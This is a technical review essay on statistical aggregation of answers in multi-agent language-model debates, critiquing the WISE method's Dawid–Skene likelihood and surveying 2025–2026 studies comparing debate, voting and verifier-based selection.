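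Suppose that two solvers, each right 60% of the time, choose among five equally likely options, and that wrong answers are spread evenly. One answers A and the other B. The probability of these answers is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 if the true answer is A, 0.06 if it is B, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for each of C, D and E. A and B therefore each have a posterior of 0.06/0.15 = 0.40. Because this calculation uses only the solvers' answers, the posteriors stay the same even if a reviewer approves A and rejects B, and adding more reviewers would not change them.

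Replacing the factorised prior with a general table of probabilities for each pair of mark and answer would prevent the split, but the likelihood would still not connect a mark to the answer that received it. The model could learn, for example, that problems whose true answer is A tend to receive high marks. It could not use the fact that the solver a reviewer approved had answered A, which is why the approval matters.

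The reviewers still influence WISE through their comments, which can change the solvers' answers in the next round, and through their marks, which enter the final score. If WISE chooses better answers than ordinary Dawid–Skene applied to the same debates, then according to the printed equations the improvement comes from the marks in the final score, not from a better posterior over the answers.

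### One hidden mark for several answers

The likelihood also has only one true mark per problem, although a reviewer marks several answers. If one solver answers A and another B, at most one can be right, and a perfect reviewer should mark them differently.

This can make a perfect reviewer look useless. Suppose a reviewer always judges correctly, and two solvers are each right 60% of the time, independently. The reviewer accepts both answers on 36% of problems, one on 48% and neither on 16%. A reviewer that ignored the answers and accepted each independently with probability 60% would produce the same frequencies. A model with one hidden mark per problem can fit these frequencies exactly only if the reviewer's matrix has the same row for every mark with non-zero probability, which describes a reviewer that accepts at random.

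The fit may be better with real solvers, because they tend to be right on the same easy problems. The hidden mark could then roughly measure how easy a problem is. The middle value, 1, might represent problems on which the solvers disagree, rather than ones on which the correct verdict is "cannot tell". It is hard to see what else a true mark of 1 could mean, since an answer is either right or wrong.

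The paper's notation can be read another way. In the likelihood, i refers to a problem, and EM returns one answer and one mark for each problem. In the final score, i refers to a solver, and the score needs a mark for every combination of solver and reviewer. The paper gives no step for getting from one mark per problem to one for each combination. In the main text, the subscripts on the error matrices also do not match the variables in the sums. The appendix corrects those subscripts but does not supply the missing step.

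There are at least two ways to fill the gap:

- **One answer and one mark per problem.** The program could replace all the solvers' answers in a round with the most probable answer, and all the marks with the most probable mark. The marks would then only help to choose between rounds. If the first of two rounds gave C with a mark of 2 and the second gave D with a mark of 1, the two would tie at the same score. In a one-round debate the marks could not favour one answer over another.
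- **One mark per solver's answer.** The program could treat each answer as a separate item when it fits the marks, and keep the solvers' original answers. This seems more sensible, and the final score would then choose A in the example above. But the solvers' estimated error matrices would have no effect on the result.

The second interpretation can go wrong when the solvers differ in ability. Suppose that a solver with 90% accuracy answers A and gets a 1, while one with 40% accuracy answers B and gets a 2. B wins by two to one. Based on the solvers' accuracies alone, A is 13.5 times as probable as B. If the reviewer approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and is equally likely to be unsure about either, its scores reduce this ratio to about 5, so A is still the better choice.

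Another disadvantage of fitting each round separately is that, if finished problems drop out of the later fits, the error matrices for later rounds will depend on a small number of unusually difficult problems. Debates between strong models lasted fewer than 1.5 rounds on average, so fewer than a quarter of the problems can have reached a third round.

### Earlier models of authors and reviewers

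Crowdsourcing researchers had already built models that connect a review to the work under review. *Statistical Quality Estimation for General Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Baba and Kashima, 2013) covers tasks such as logo design, where voting is impossible because two people almost never produce the same thing. Some workers create the pieces, and others grade them.

Their model gives each piece a hidden quality, which is the sum of its author's ability and a random amount specific to the piece. A reviewer's score is this quality plus the reviewer's bias and another random amount, and a set of thresholds turns the score into a grade, such as "fair" or "good". Good grades therefore raise the estimate of an author's ability, which in turn raises the estimated quality of the author's other work.

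As a simplified example, suppose that the grade is the score itself, with no thresholds. An author's work has an average quality of 4, a reviewer tends to be half a point too generous, and the random amounts in the piece and the review have the same variance. If the reviewer gives a new piece by this author a 3, the corrected score is 2.5, and the best estimate of the piece's quality is halfway between 4 and 2.5, or 3.25.

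Baba and Kashima tested the model on logo design, image description and translation. It usually did significantly better than majority voting and a modified version of Dawid–Skene, especially when there were few reviewers. It worked even with one reviewer per piece, because the author's record provided additional evidence. On translation, majority voting correlated best with the "true" grades, perhaps because most of the translation reviewers were reliable. The true grades were themselves majority votes over many labels, which may have favoured voting somewhat.

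A later model covers work that belongs to one of several classes. Sato and Miyazawa (2020), in *Quality Estimation for Partially Subjective Classification Tasks via Crowdsourcing*, asked 138 people to read sentences aloud in a tone of agreement, disagreement, stalling or questioning. Twenty reviewers then classified 32,148 recordings without knowing which tone the speaker intended. The model represents each recording by four shares that add up to one, so a recording can be partly a question and partly a disagreement. The shares depend on the speaker's ability to produce the intended tone, and the reviewers' classifications depend on the shares. On 342 test recordings that one of the researchers had sorted into 11 categories, the model was right 62% of the time, compared with 48% for a vote.

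Reviewers can also compare pieces of work instead of grading them, as in *Pairwise HITS* (Sunahase, Baba and Kashima). This prevents a lenient reviewer from approving everything.

These models connect the two stages through the quality of each piece, but they do not use agreement between authors, because logos and recordings do not match the way answers do. In a debate about multiple-choice questions, agreement between solvers is evidence, so a suitable model should use both this agreement and the connection between stages.

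### Letting the mark depend on the answer

The first improvement on WISE's single hidden mark is to give each response its own hidden label, right or wrong. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does this with a set of imperfect verifiers, which act as reviewers. It multiplies the prior probability that a response is right by the probability of each verifier's verdict if the response were right, does the same for wrong, and rescales the two products to sum to one. The prior is estimated from a small set of labelled examples. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses one label per response, but needs no labelled data to estimate how often each verifier accepts right responses and rejects wrong ones.

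Using one label per response ignores that different answers to a multiple-choice question cannot both be right. Suppose again that the two 60% solvers answered A and B, and that the reviewer approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If we consider each response separately, approving A raises the probability that it is right from 60% to 80%, and rejecting B lowers the probability that it is right from 60% to 30%, so the two probabilities add up to 110%.

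The better approach keeps the true answer as the only hidden variable and lets each mark depend on whether the marked answer equals it. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived a rule of this kind for one language model, which answers a question many times, and one process reward model, which is trained to score the steps of a solution. They used labelled questions to estimate the distributions of scores for right and wrong answers.

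The following model extends their rule to several solvers and several reviewers and estimates the reliabilities by EM. It is a derivation for comparison with WISE, and neither Kuang and colleagues nor Cherian and colleagues propose or test it. Let ψᵣ(right, v) be the probability that reviewer r gives the mark v to a right answer, and ψᵣ(wrong, v) the probability that it gives v to a wrong one. The posterior of option k is then

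qᵢ(k) ∝ πₖ ∏ₛ [θₛ(k, yᵢₛ) ∏ᵣ ψᵣ(c, vᵢₛᵣ)]

where c is "right" if solver s answered k and "wrong" otherwise, and the symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to one. The sum no longer splits, because the same k determines both the solvers' factors and the reviewers'.

For the two solvers and one reviewer, the calculation is:

| True answer | Solvers answer A and B | Reviewer approves A | Reviewer rejects B | Product | Posterior |
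|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0336 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0036 | 0.08 |
| C, D or E (each) | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0021 | 0.05 |

The coupled model gives A a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the factorised one. C, D and E together still have a probability of about 0.14, since both solvers could be wrong.

For one-coin solvers, the coupled rule is a weighted vote. Each solver adds to its chosen option the usual weight plus a term for each review:

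ln((K − 1)aₛ / (1 − aₛ)) + Σᵣ ln(ψᵣ(right, vᵢₛᵣ) / ψᵣ(wrong, vᵢₛᵣ))

With a single reviewer, this equals the weight in the theorem by Kuang and colleagues. In the example, each solver's accuracy gives it a weight of ln 6, or 1.79. Approval adds ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, and rejection subtracts ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25, so the total is 2.77 for A and 0.54 for B.

A rejected answer can have a negative weight. A solver that is right 30% of the time has a weight of 0.54, which becomes −0.71 after the reviewer rejects its answer. That answer is then less probable than an option nobody chose, whereas WISE's final score gives a rejected answer zero. Negative weights seem to matter in practice. Kuang and colleagues found that low scores consistently required them across combinations of five language models and seven reward models. On two sets of mathematics problems, their calibrated weights outperformed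 a vote weighted by the raw scores while using about 37% and 21% as much computation.

### Estimating the coupled model

The M-step for the solvers and the class priors is the same as in ordinary Dawid–Skene, but it uses the coupled posterior, so the marks now help to estimate the solvers' error matrices. For the reviewers, each mark counts partly as a mark for a right answer and partly as one for a wrong answer, according to the posterior of the answer it refers to:

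- ψᵣ(right, v) = [Σ qᵢ(yᵢₛ) over the answers that reviewer r marked v] / [Σ qᵢ(yᵢₛ) over all the answers it marked]
- ψᵣ(wrong, v) = [Σ (1 − qᵢ(yᵢₛ)) over the answers that reviewer r marked v] / [Σ (1 − qᵢ(yᵢₛ)) over all the answers it marked]

In the example, the approval of A counts as 0.77 of an approval of a right answer and 0.23 of an approval of a wrong one. The rejection of B counts as 0.08 of a rejection of a right answer and 0.92 of a rejection of a wrong one.

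Each reviewer has four free parameters, compared with six in WISE, because an answer has two possible states instead of three possible true marks. There is also plenty of data to estimate them, since with three solvers and 840 problems each reviewer gives 2,520 marks per round. If 40% of the answers were wrong and we knew which ones, we could estimate a 30% rate of approving wrong answers with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

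The marks can also make up for a shortage of solvers. Two solvers' answers alone never determine their accuracies. With a reviewer, the solvers either agree or disagree and the reviewer approves or rejects each answer, which makes eight possible patterns. That gives seven free frequencies for four unknowns: the solvers' two accuracies and the reviewer's two approval rates. At the values in the example, any small change in the unknowns would change at least one frequency, so with enough problems we can distinguish those values from nearby ones. A second, quite different solution may still exist, and the argument assumes that the reviewer's two marks are independent once we know which answers are right.

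When a question has no fixed options, the model also needs an assumption about which answers are possible. Rozza and colleagues assume that at least one agent gave the true answer, and spread each agent's error probability over the other answers given. The coupled model can do the same without changing the reviewers' tables, since these only distinguish right from wrong. But the assumption makes the posterior more confident. If A and B were the only possible answers in the example, the probability of A would be 90% instead of 77%, because the model would assign no probability to both solvers being wrong.

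### When a review can overturn a majority

The coupled rule also determines how reliable a reviewer must be to overrule a vote. Suppose three solvers with 60% accuracy answer A, A and B, which makes A six times as probable as B. If a reviewer looks at each distinct answer once, approves B and rejects A, its verdicts multiply the odds of B against A by (0.8/0.3) × (0.7/0.2), or about 9.3, so B becomes about 1.6 times as probable as A. If three solvers had answered A and one B, the vote would make A 36 times as probable as B, and the same review would not be enough to overrule it.

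Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state this condition in general form in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. A verdict's likelihood ratio is the probability of that verdict on a right answer divided by its probability on a wrong one. The verdict should overturn a vote only if this ratio exceeds the odds of the majority answer divided by the odds of its rival. They estimated the odds for each number of votes from labelled development questions, then used this threshold to predict whether a given checker would help.

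Their procedure takes four solutions from a model and calls a checker only if the answers differ. The checker receives one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. In WISE, by contrast, a reviewer marks the same answer once for every solver that gave it. If the reviewer in the three-solver example rejected both solutions that led to A, the coupled formula would count two independent rejections, and B would appear 5.4 times as probable as A instead of 1.6 times. The correct ratio is probably closer to 1.6 when the two solutions use the same argument, because whatever leads the reviewer to reject one will lead it to reject the other.

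### Reviewers that share the solvers' mistakes

Independence is even more doubtful when the same model solves and reviews. In the extreme case, the reviewer is the model that answered A, and it always approves its own answer and rejects any other. Its marks then add no information beyond its answer. The correct posterior of A is 0.40, but the coupled rule gives 0.77 because it counts one opinion twice. The factorised model gives the correct posterior here, but only because it ignores the marks.

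Real models are less extreme, but they judge their own work leniently. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from another model in their family, such as a smaller model from the same series, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

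Lu and colleagues measure a reviewer's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. In the example, 80% of accepted answers are right and the solver's accuracy is 60%, so the gain is 20 percentage points. If the reviewer accepted 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the gain would be less than seven points. In their tests, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a reviewer from another model family.

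Agrawal and colleagues found that self-review can reduce accuracy. When the solvers checked their own solutions, accuracy on three sets of questions was 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 percentage points lower than with majority voting. With a stronger, independent checker using the same prompt and decision rule, their procedure improved on majority voting by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. The checker had helped to select some of these questions, but the gains on the others were similar, at 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

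A coupled model could give each reviewer one table for its own answers and another for everyone else's. If a model approves 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its approval of its own answer would then have almost no weight. Separate tables would not remove all of the dependence, since a model that mistakenly believes the answer is A is also likely to reject a correct B. WISE's instruction to check the solution without solving the problem may help, but it would be safer to leave out models' reviews of their own answers and choose reviewers from other model families.

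Different reviewers can also make the same mistakes. In the data analysed in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. If each judge independently accepted 30% of wrong answers, this would happen to only about 1% of them. Iyengar also shows that accepting answers by majority vote can make the accepted answers less reliable than relying on one judge. This happens when voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones, as it did on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

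Lee and colleagues tested a way of combining verifiers that assumes they are all independent once we know whether a response is right. It did worse than an unweighted combination in seven of ten settings. Their own method converts each verifier's scores into yes-or-no verdicts, using the cut-offs that make the verdicts look as independent as possible in groups of three. The method can check this independence without knowing which responses are right.

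The coupled model could avoid the assumption of independent reviewers by treating the number of approvals as a single mark. With three reviewers and yes-or-no verdicts, an answer would get a mark from 0 to 3, and EM would estimate how often right and wrong answers receive each mark. If the reviewers in the example were independent, three approvals would multiply the odds that an answer is right by 19. If they always gave the same verdict, three approvals would be no stronger evidence than one and would multiply the odds by only 2.7. Multiplying the reviewers' separate ratios gives 19 in both cases, while a table for the combined mark can fit either case or anything in between. However, counting approvals gives every reviewer the same influence, so it suits reviewers of similar ability.

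## What the debate experiments found

Cherian and colleagues' tests of WISE seem to be the only published debate experiments that compare Dawid–Skene with majority voting and other aggregators. Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 compare debating with voting, or test other kinds of aggregator. These studies help separate the debate's contribution to WISE's accuracy from that of the final aggregation.

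### The tests of WISE

Cherian and colleagues used four sets of problems:

| Data set | Problems | Content | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-840 | 840 | Competition mathematics for school grades 1 to 12, mostly with a picture | Five options |
| VisualPuzzles | 1,168 | Picture puzzles that test several kinds of reasoning | Four options |
| EvoChart-QA | 320 | Difficult questions about charts | Short free text |
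| SMART-840++ | 825 | New versions of 55 SMART-840 puzzles | Five options |

They made the last set themselves. A program redraws each of the 55 puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with three versions per level, so the models cannot have seen these versions in training.

The solvers included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL 2.5. Some reviewers, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, could read only text. These models mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the comparisons between methods are more useful than the accuracies.

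The table gives the percentage of problems each aggregator answered correctly. "Weighted vote" means WISE's final score calculated from the reviewers' original marks, without EM.

| Data set | Solvers | Reviewers | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE | Weighted vote | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-840 | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Gemma 3 | The same three | 63.9 | 65.3 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
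| SMART-840 | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Phi-4 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| SMART-840 | GPT-4o, Qwen-VL | Qwen-VL, Phi-4, Llama, Gemma 3 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| SMART-840 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 46.8 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 47.4 | 48.2 |
| VisualPuzzles | o4-mini, Claude 3.7, Gemma 3 | The same three | 57.3 | 56.1 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 59.8 |
| SMART-840++ | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 | The same two | 24.8 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 26.0 | 26.9 |
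| SMART-840++ | o4-mini, Claude 3.7 | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, o1-mini | 21.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |

WISE had the highest score in six of the seven rows. In the second, plain Dawid–Skene beat it by 0.3 points. Averaged over the rows, WISE scored 2.2 points higher than majority voting, MACE 0.8 and plain Dawid–Skene 0.4. Cherian and colleagues also tested three other methods, which on average beat majority voting by 1.0 points (Zero-Based Skill), 0.8 (Wawa) and 0.5 (M-MSR).

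The full Dawid–Skene model improved on majority voting by less than any of the simpler methods did. This is expected on multiple-choice questions, where most entries in a full error matrix fit noise. On VisualPuzzles, it did worse than majority voting. Kohli found the same on a panel without debate, where Dawid–Skene labelled 70.7% of sentence pairs correctly and majority voting labelled 72.0% correctly.

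Scores can also vary for reasons other than how the methods weight the solvers. In the fourth row, GPT-4o is the only solver, yet the scores range from 46.5% for M-MSR to 48.2% for WISE, presumably because the methods treat the marks and the successive rounds differently.

### What the other aggregators did not receive

Cherian and colleagues applied each standard method to the solvers' answers, then took a weighted vote. They did not use the joint EM step with these methods, which in WISE also corrects the reviewers' marks. Since the WISE likelihood as printed splits into two parts, the 2.8-point difference between Dawid–Skene and WISE in the first row should come from the corrected marks.

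WISE also beat the weighted vote in all seven rows, by 1.6 points on average, the most consistent result in the table. In the second row, weighting votes by the original marks put accuracy two points below that of a plain vote, but the EM step raised it above the plain vote's.

The reviewers' estimated error matrices suggest why correcting the marks could help. When the estimated true mark was 2, meaning correct, GPT-4.1 gave a 2 in 41% of cases and Gemma 3 in 69%. When it was 1, GPT-4.1 gave a 2 in 3% of cases and Gemma 3 in 25%. A 2 from GPT-4.1 is therefore rarer and stronger evidence than a 2 from Gemma 3, but the weighted vote counts both reviewers' marks equally.

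MACE came within 1.1 points of WISE in the first row without correction of the marks. A version of MACE with corrected marks might do as well as WISE or better, but the experiments did not include one.

### Sampling error and paired tests

An accuracy of 65% on 840 problems has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 840), or about 1.6 percentage points. If two methods had each answered a different set of 840 problems, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. WISE's lead of 2.8 points over Dawid–Skene would then be 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

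That calculation is too pessimistic, because both methods used the same debates. Both methods get the easy problems right and the hard ones wrong, so much of the chance variation cancels out. Only the problems that exactly one method gets right matter for the comparison. A paired test, such as McNemar's, takes the difference between the two methods' counts of these problems and divides it by the square root of the sum of the two counts.

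Cherian and colleagues report only the totals, so readers cannot test whether WISE's leads are statistically significant. The test depends on how many problems only one of the two methods being compared got right. WISE's lead over Dawid–Skene is about 24 problems. If WISE alone was right on 62 problems and Dawid–Skene alone on 38, the lead would be 24/√100, or 2.4 standard errors, which is above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With 112 and 88 problems, it would be only 1.7. The lead is significant if the two methods differ in this way on fewer than about 150 problems. For WISE's lead over MACE, which is about nine problems, the limit is only about 21. WISE's lead over majority voting in the first row is about 35 problems, which would be significant unless the two differed on more than 320. That seems unlikely for two rules applied to the same answers.

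Another debate study shows how much pairing can matter. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide when to overturn a majority. It raised accuracy by 1.7 points on 1,754 questions. In an unpaired calculation, this gain is about 1.2 standard errors, the same as WISE's lead over Dawid–Skene. But the program corrected 39 wrong answers and made only nine right answers wrong. In a paired calculation, which depends only on those 48 questions, the gain is 4.3 standard errors. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers tuned the program's thresholds on the same questions they used to score it.

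Even a paired comparison is imprecise when the test is very small. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paired comparison of debates with votes on 98 questions estimated the effect of debating at −2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to +3.

Two further sources of error affect the WISE results. A model gives different answers when it is run again, so a second set of debates could rank the methods differently. And the 825 problems in SMART-840++ are versions of only 55 puzzles. If a model tends to solve either all 15 versions of a puzzle or none, they count for little more than one problem. If they counted for exactly one, the standard error of a 25% score would be 5.8 points instead of 1.5, although pairing would again reduce the error of a difference between two methods' scores.

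### Gains from debating and gains from aggregating

The headline comparison in the WISE paper is with RECONCILE, an earlier kind of debate in which the agents state how confident they are. With GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Gemma 3, RECONCILE scored 62.0% on SMART-840 and WISE scored 68.1%. This difference mixes two changes, the way the agents debate and the way the program combines their answers. Other results in the paper help to separate them:

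| Method on SMART-840 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one answer | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1, several answers and a vote | 63.2% |
| RECONCILE | 62.0% |
| WISE debate, majority vote | 63.9% |
| WISE debate, WISE aggregation | 68.1% |

With a majority vote at the end, the WISE debate scored 1.9 points higher than RECONCILE and only 0.7 points higher than asking GPT-4.1 repeatedly. The aggregation added another 4.2 points, so in this configuration most of the improvement over the strongest model came after the debate.

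This division is only approximate. A majority vote weights Gemma 3's answers the same as GPT-4.1's, so it may hide some of the benefit of the debate. The debate also produces the reviewers' marks, which the WISE aggregation depends on. The cleanest test would be to apply every aggregator to the three solvers' first answers, before any feedback, and again to their later answers.

Cherian and colleagues compared methods that made roughly equal numbers of calls to language models. WISE scored 68.1%, and a vote over repeated answers from four models scored 56.6%. But one of the four was Qwen-VL, which is right only 37% of the time and took no part in the WISE debate. Repeated answers from GPT-4.1 alone scored 63.2%, and this fairer comparison reduces WISE's lead from more than eleven points to about five.

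Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a fairer test of debate itself, using 23 small open models. For each debate, with three agents and three rounds, they took nine independent answers from the same model and held a majority vote. Each task had 100 problems, and the accuracies are averages over the models:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
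| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| General knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate was clearly better than a single answer but no better than a vote. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), mainly because the agents had to reread one another's answers.

WISE mixes different models. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether this makes debate more useful, using 80 teams of three different models on four tasks. The debates scored 1.04 points lower than majority votes by the same models (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). Debate in the mixed teams overturned 64% of the wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% in teams of identical models, but a majority vote over the same number of independent answers did at least as well. In a smaller test, nearly all the benefit of debate came from the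 first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that long debates could exceed the amount of text a model can read, without any warning. Correcting this changed one comparison from a 1.8-point loss for debate to a tie. Small deficits for debate in other studies could have the same cause.

The results are similar when the limit is on the amount of reasoning instead of the number of answers. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and debates the same total number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, single models averaged 39.0% and debates 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debates averaged 37.0% and single models 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela point out that 100 tokens is too few for any useful reasoning.

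They also give a theoretical argument. An agent writes its messages from the information it already has, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the agent had. A single agent that used all its information perfectly would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the messages. The argument applies best to several copies of one model, because a team of different models may have information that no single member has.

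Extra agents do not always help, even without a fixed budget. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), seven agents from a mix of three models debated and took a majority vote. They scored 92.6% on general knowledge, against 90.8% for a single agent, but 80.2% on questions about contracts, against 83.4% for the single agent. In both cases the debate used nearly six times as many tokens as the single agent.

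*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about debate, but its results support that conclusion only weakly. Seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds about which of several outputs was better, or whether a statement was true. Across 22 combinations of model and data set, debate beat a majority vote in 15, lost in six and tied in one. The average gain was 0.3 points. Results ranged from a gain of 4.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on a test of following instructions to a loss of 7.8 points for Llama 3.1 on a test of reasoning.

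Hu and colleagues also prove that debate is more accurate than the initial vote under certain assumptions. One is that the agents' responses in every round are independent, given the underlying interpretation of the question. They concede that copying between agents may violate this assumption. The six losses show that at least one of the assumptions can fail in practice.

### Estimated and measured reliability

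The WISE paper contains enough information to check some of the estimated error matrices against measured accuracy. If the true answers are spread evenly over the options, an agent's estimated accuracy is the average of the diagonal entries in its matrix.

The paper's "Avg. Error" column gives this average for SMART-840 and SMART-840++, so higher values mean a better agent, although the caption says the opposite. The text describes the column as the average of all the numbers in the matrix, which cannot be right because each row has five numbers that add up to one, so that average would always be 0.2.

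| Data set | Solver | Estimated accuracy | Measured accuracy, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-840 | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 60.6% |
| SMART-840 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 56% | 44.3% |
| SMART-840 | Gemma 3 | 61% | 38.6% |
| SMART-840++ | o4-mini | 86% | Not reported |
| SMART-840++ | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43% | 18.1% |

Every estimate that can be checked is 12 to 25 percentage points too high. The ranking is also partly wrong, since the method rates Gemma 3 above Claude on SMART-840 although Claude is more accurate.

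The matrices and the measured accuracies should differ somewhat, because the matrices are averages over the rounds of a debate, while the measured accuracies come from one answer without feedback, and feedback may have improved the later answers. But this cannot explain most of the gap. If GPT-4.1 had been right 86% of the time during the debates, always using its answer would have scored about 86%, while the best aggregator scored 68.1%. Later rounds also contain mainly hard problems, where high accuracy is less likely.

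A more plausible explanation is that the method counts shared mistakes as correct answers, and debate makes such mistakes more likely. WISE's solvers do not read one another's solutions, but they all get feedback from the same reviewers, and a debate continues until they agree or run out of rounds.

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the seven judges quickly came to agree. On one data set, by the second round, usually either all seven were right or none was. Such answers would give Dawid–Skene almost no information. If the agents always agreed, EM would rate each of them as perfect, whatever their real accuracy. Debate does not always make agents converge. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that agents debating 50 political and social questions ended with the option they had started with in at least 92% of comparisons. When agents do converge, their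 first answers are better than their later ones for estimating reliability.

The clearest failed estimate was on SMART-840++. The fit with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 as solvers put o4-mini's accuracy at 86%, but another debate with the same solvers and partly different reviewers scored 23.8%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Two solvers' answers cannot determine both accuracies, so it was impossible to tell from the data which solver was better. In the one-coin model, accuracies of 86% for o4-mini and 43% for Claude imply the same rate of agreement as the reverse.

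### How the estimates affect the votes

Inflated estimates do not always lead to wrong answers, because the final choice depends on how the agents' weights compare. In the one-coin model, the estimated accuracies on SMART-840 give weights of 3.2 for GPT-4.1, 1.6 for Claude and 1.8 for Gemma 3. The measured accuracies give 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9 respectively. In both cases, Claude and Gemma 3 together slightly outweigh GPT-4.1. A weighted vote would therefore match a majority vote whenever two solvers agree, and would follow GPT-4.1 when all three differ.

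The full error matrices give less predictable results. Suppose that GPT-4.1 gives one letter, Claude and Gemma 3 both give another, and the class priors are equal. If GPT-4.1 answers A and the others answer B, A is twice as probable as B under the estimated matrices. If GPT-4.1 answers B and the others answer C, C is 2.7 times as probable as B. GPT-4.1's answer is the more probable one for eight of the 20 possible pairs of letters, and the other two solvers' answer is for the remaining twelve.

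The problems give no reason to treat these cases differently. Some of the decisions depend on entries that appear as 0.00 in the paper, such as the probability that GPT-4.1 answers A when the truth is C. The printed matrices are averages, so the program's decisions in a given round may have differed, but they show how a full matrix can turn chance differences between answer letters into different decision rules. This may be why MACE scored 1.7 points higher than Dawid–Skene in the same debates.

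### Four options, five rows

VisualPuzzles has four options per question, yet the paper's error matrices for it have five rows and five columns. This is probably because Cherian and colleagues used the same prompts throughout, and these ask solvers to choose one of five options, from A to E. According to the matrices, the solvers did sometimes answer E. For example, Claude answered E 29% of the time when the estimated true answer was D.

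Nothing in EM rules out E as an answer, so it can treat E as a real class and assign problems to it. According to the printed matrix, o4-mini is right 79% of the time when the true answer is E, although no problem has that answer. Suppose that o4-mini answers E, Claude A and Gemma 3 D. With equal class priors, these matrices would give E a probability of 73%, so Dawid–Skene would choose a wrong answer. A majority vote would tie three ways and might choose A or D. The paper does not give the class priors, and a low prior for E would make such mistakes rarer. Still, they may partly explain why Dawid–Skene did worse than majority voting on VisualPuzzles. Removing E from the instructions and fixing its prior at zero would prevent them.

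The VisualPuzzles matrices also do not match the "Avg. Error" column. Their diagonals average 0.72 for o4-mini, 0.37 for Claude and 0.49 for Gemma 3, while the column gives 0.77, 0.44 and 0.30. The paper's numbers for this data set are therefore too unreliable to compare with measured accuracy.

Neither WISE's aggregation nor any of the crowdsourcing methods has a score on EvoChart-QA. The answers in that dataset are numbers or short phrases that differ from chart to chart, so there is no common set of options for which to estimate each agent's error rates. The reported 75.4% comes from the weighted vote. A majority vote scored 74.4%, a difference of about three questions out of 320.

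A one-coin model like that of Rozza and colleagues could still have handled these answers, because it requires only a record of which ones match. Cherian and colleagues used Phi-4 to check whether an answer matched the correct one, and they could also have used it to group the solvers' matching answers.

### Other aggregators for debates

The study by He, Qiao and colleagues measures how much a better aggregator could improve on majority voting. They ran debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on six sets of questions. After two rounds, the agents were still split two to one on 39% of questions, and the minority agent was right in about a quarter of these splits. Majority voting scored 74.3%, while a perfect rule for choosing between the two sides would have scored 84.3%.

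A one-coin weighted vote can recover only part of these ten points. Because each agent's weight is fixed, the vote's decision on a split depends only on which agent is in the minority. It improves on majority voting only if one of the three agents is right more often than the other two when it disagrees with both.

He, Qiao and colleagues instead trained a classifier on questions with known answers, using 22 features of each debate, such as whether the lone agent kept its position throughout and how often the other agents endorsed its reasoning. The classifier yielded the 1.7-point gain, which fell to 1.1 points with one threshold for all six data sets instead of a separate one for each. Asking GPT-4o to read the debates and choose lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, because it corrected 70 wrong majorities but overturned 94 right ones. The researchers did not test Dawid–Skene, so it is unclear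 how much of the classifier's gain a method without labelled questions could have achieved.

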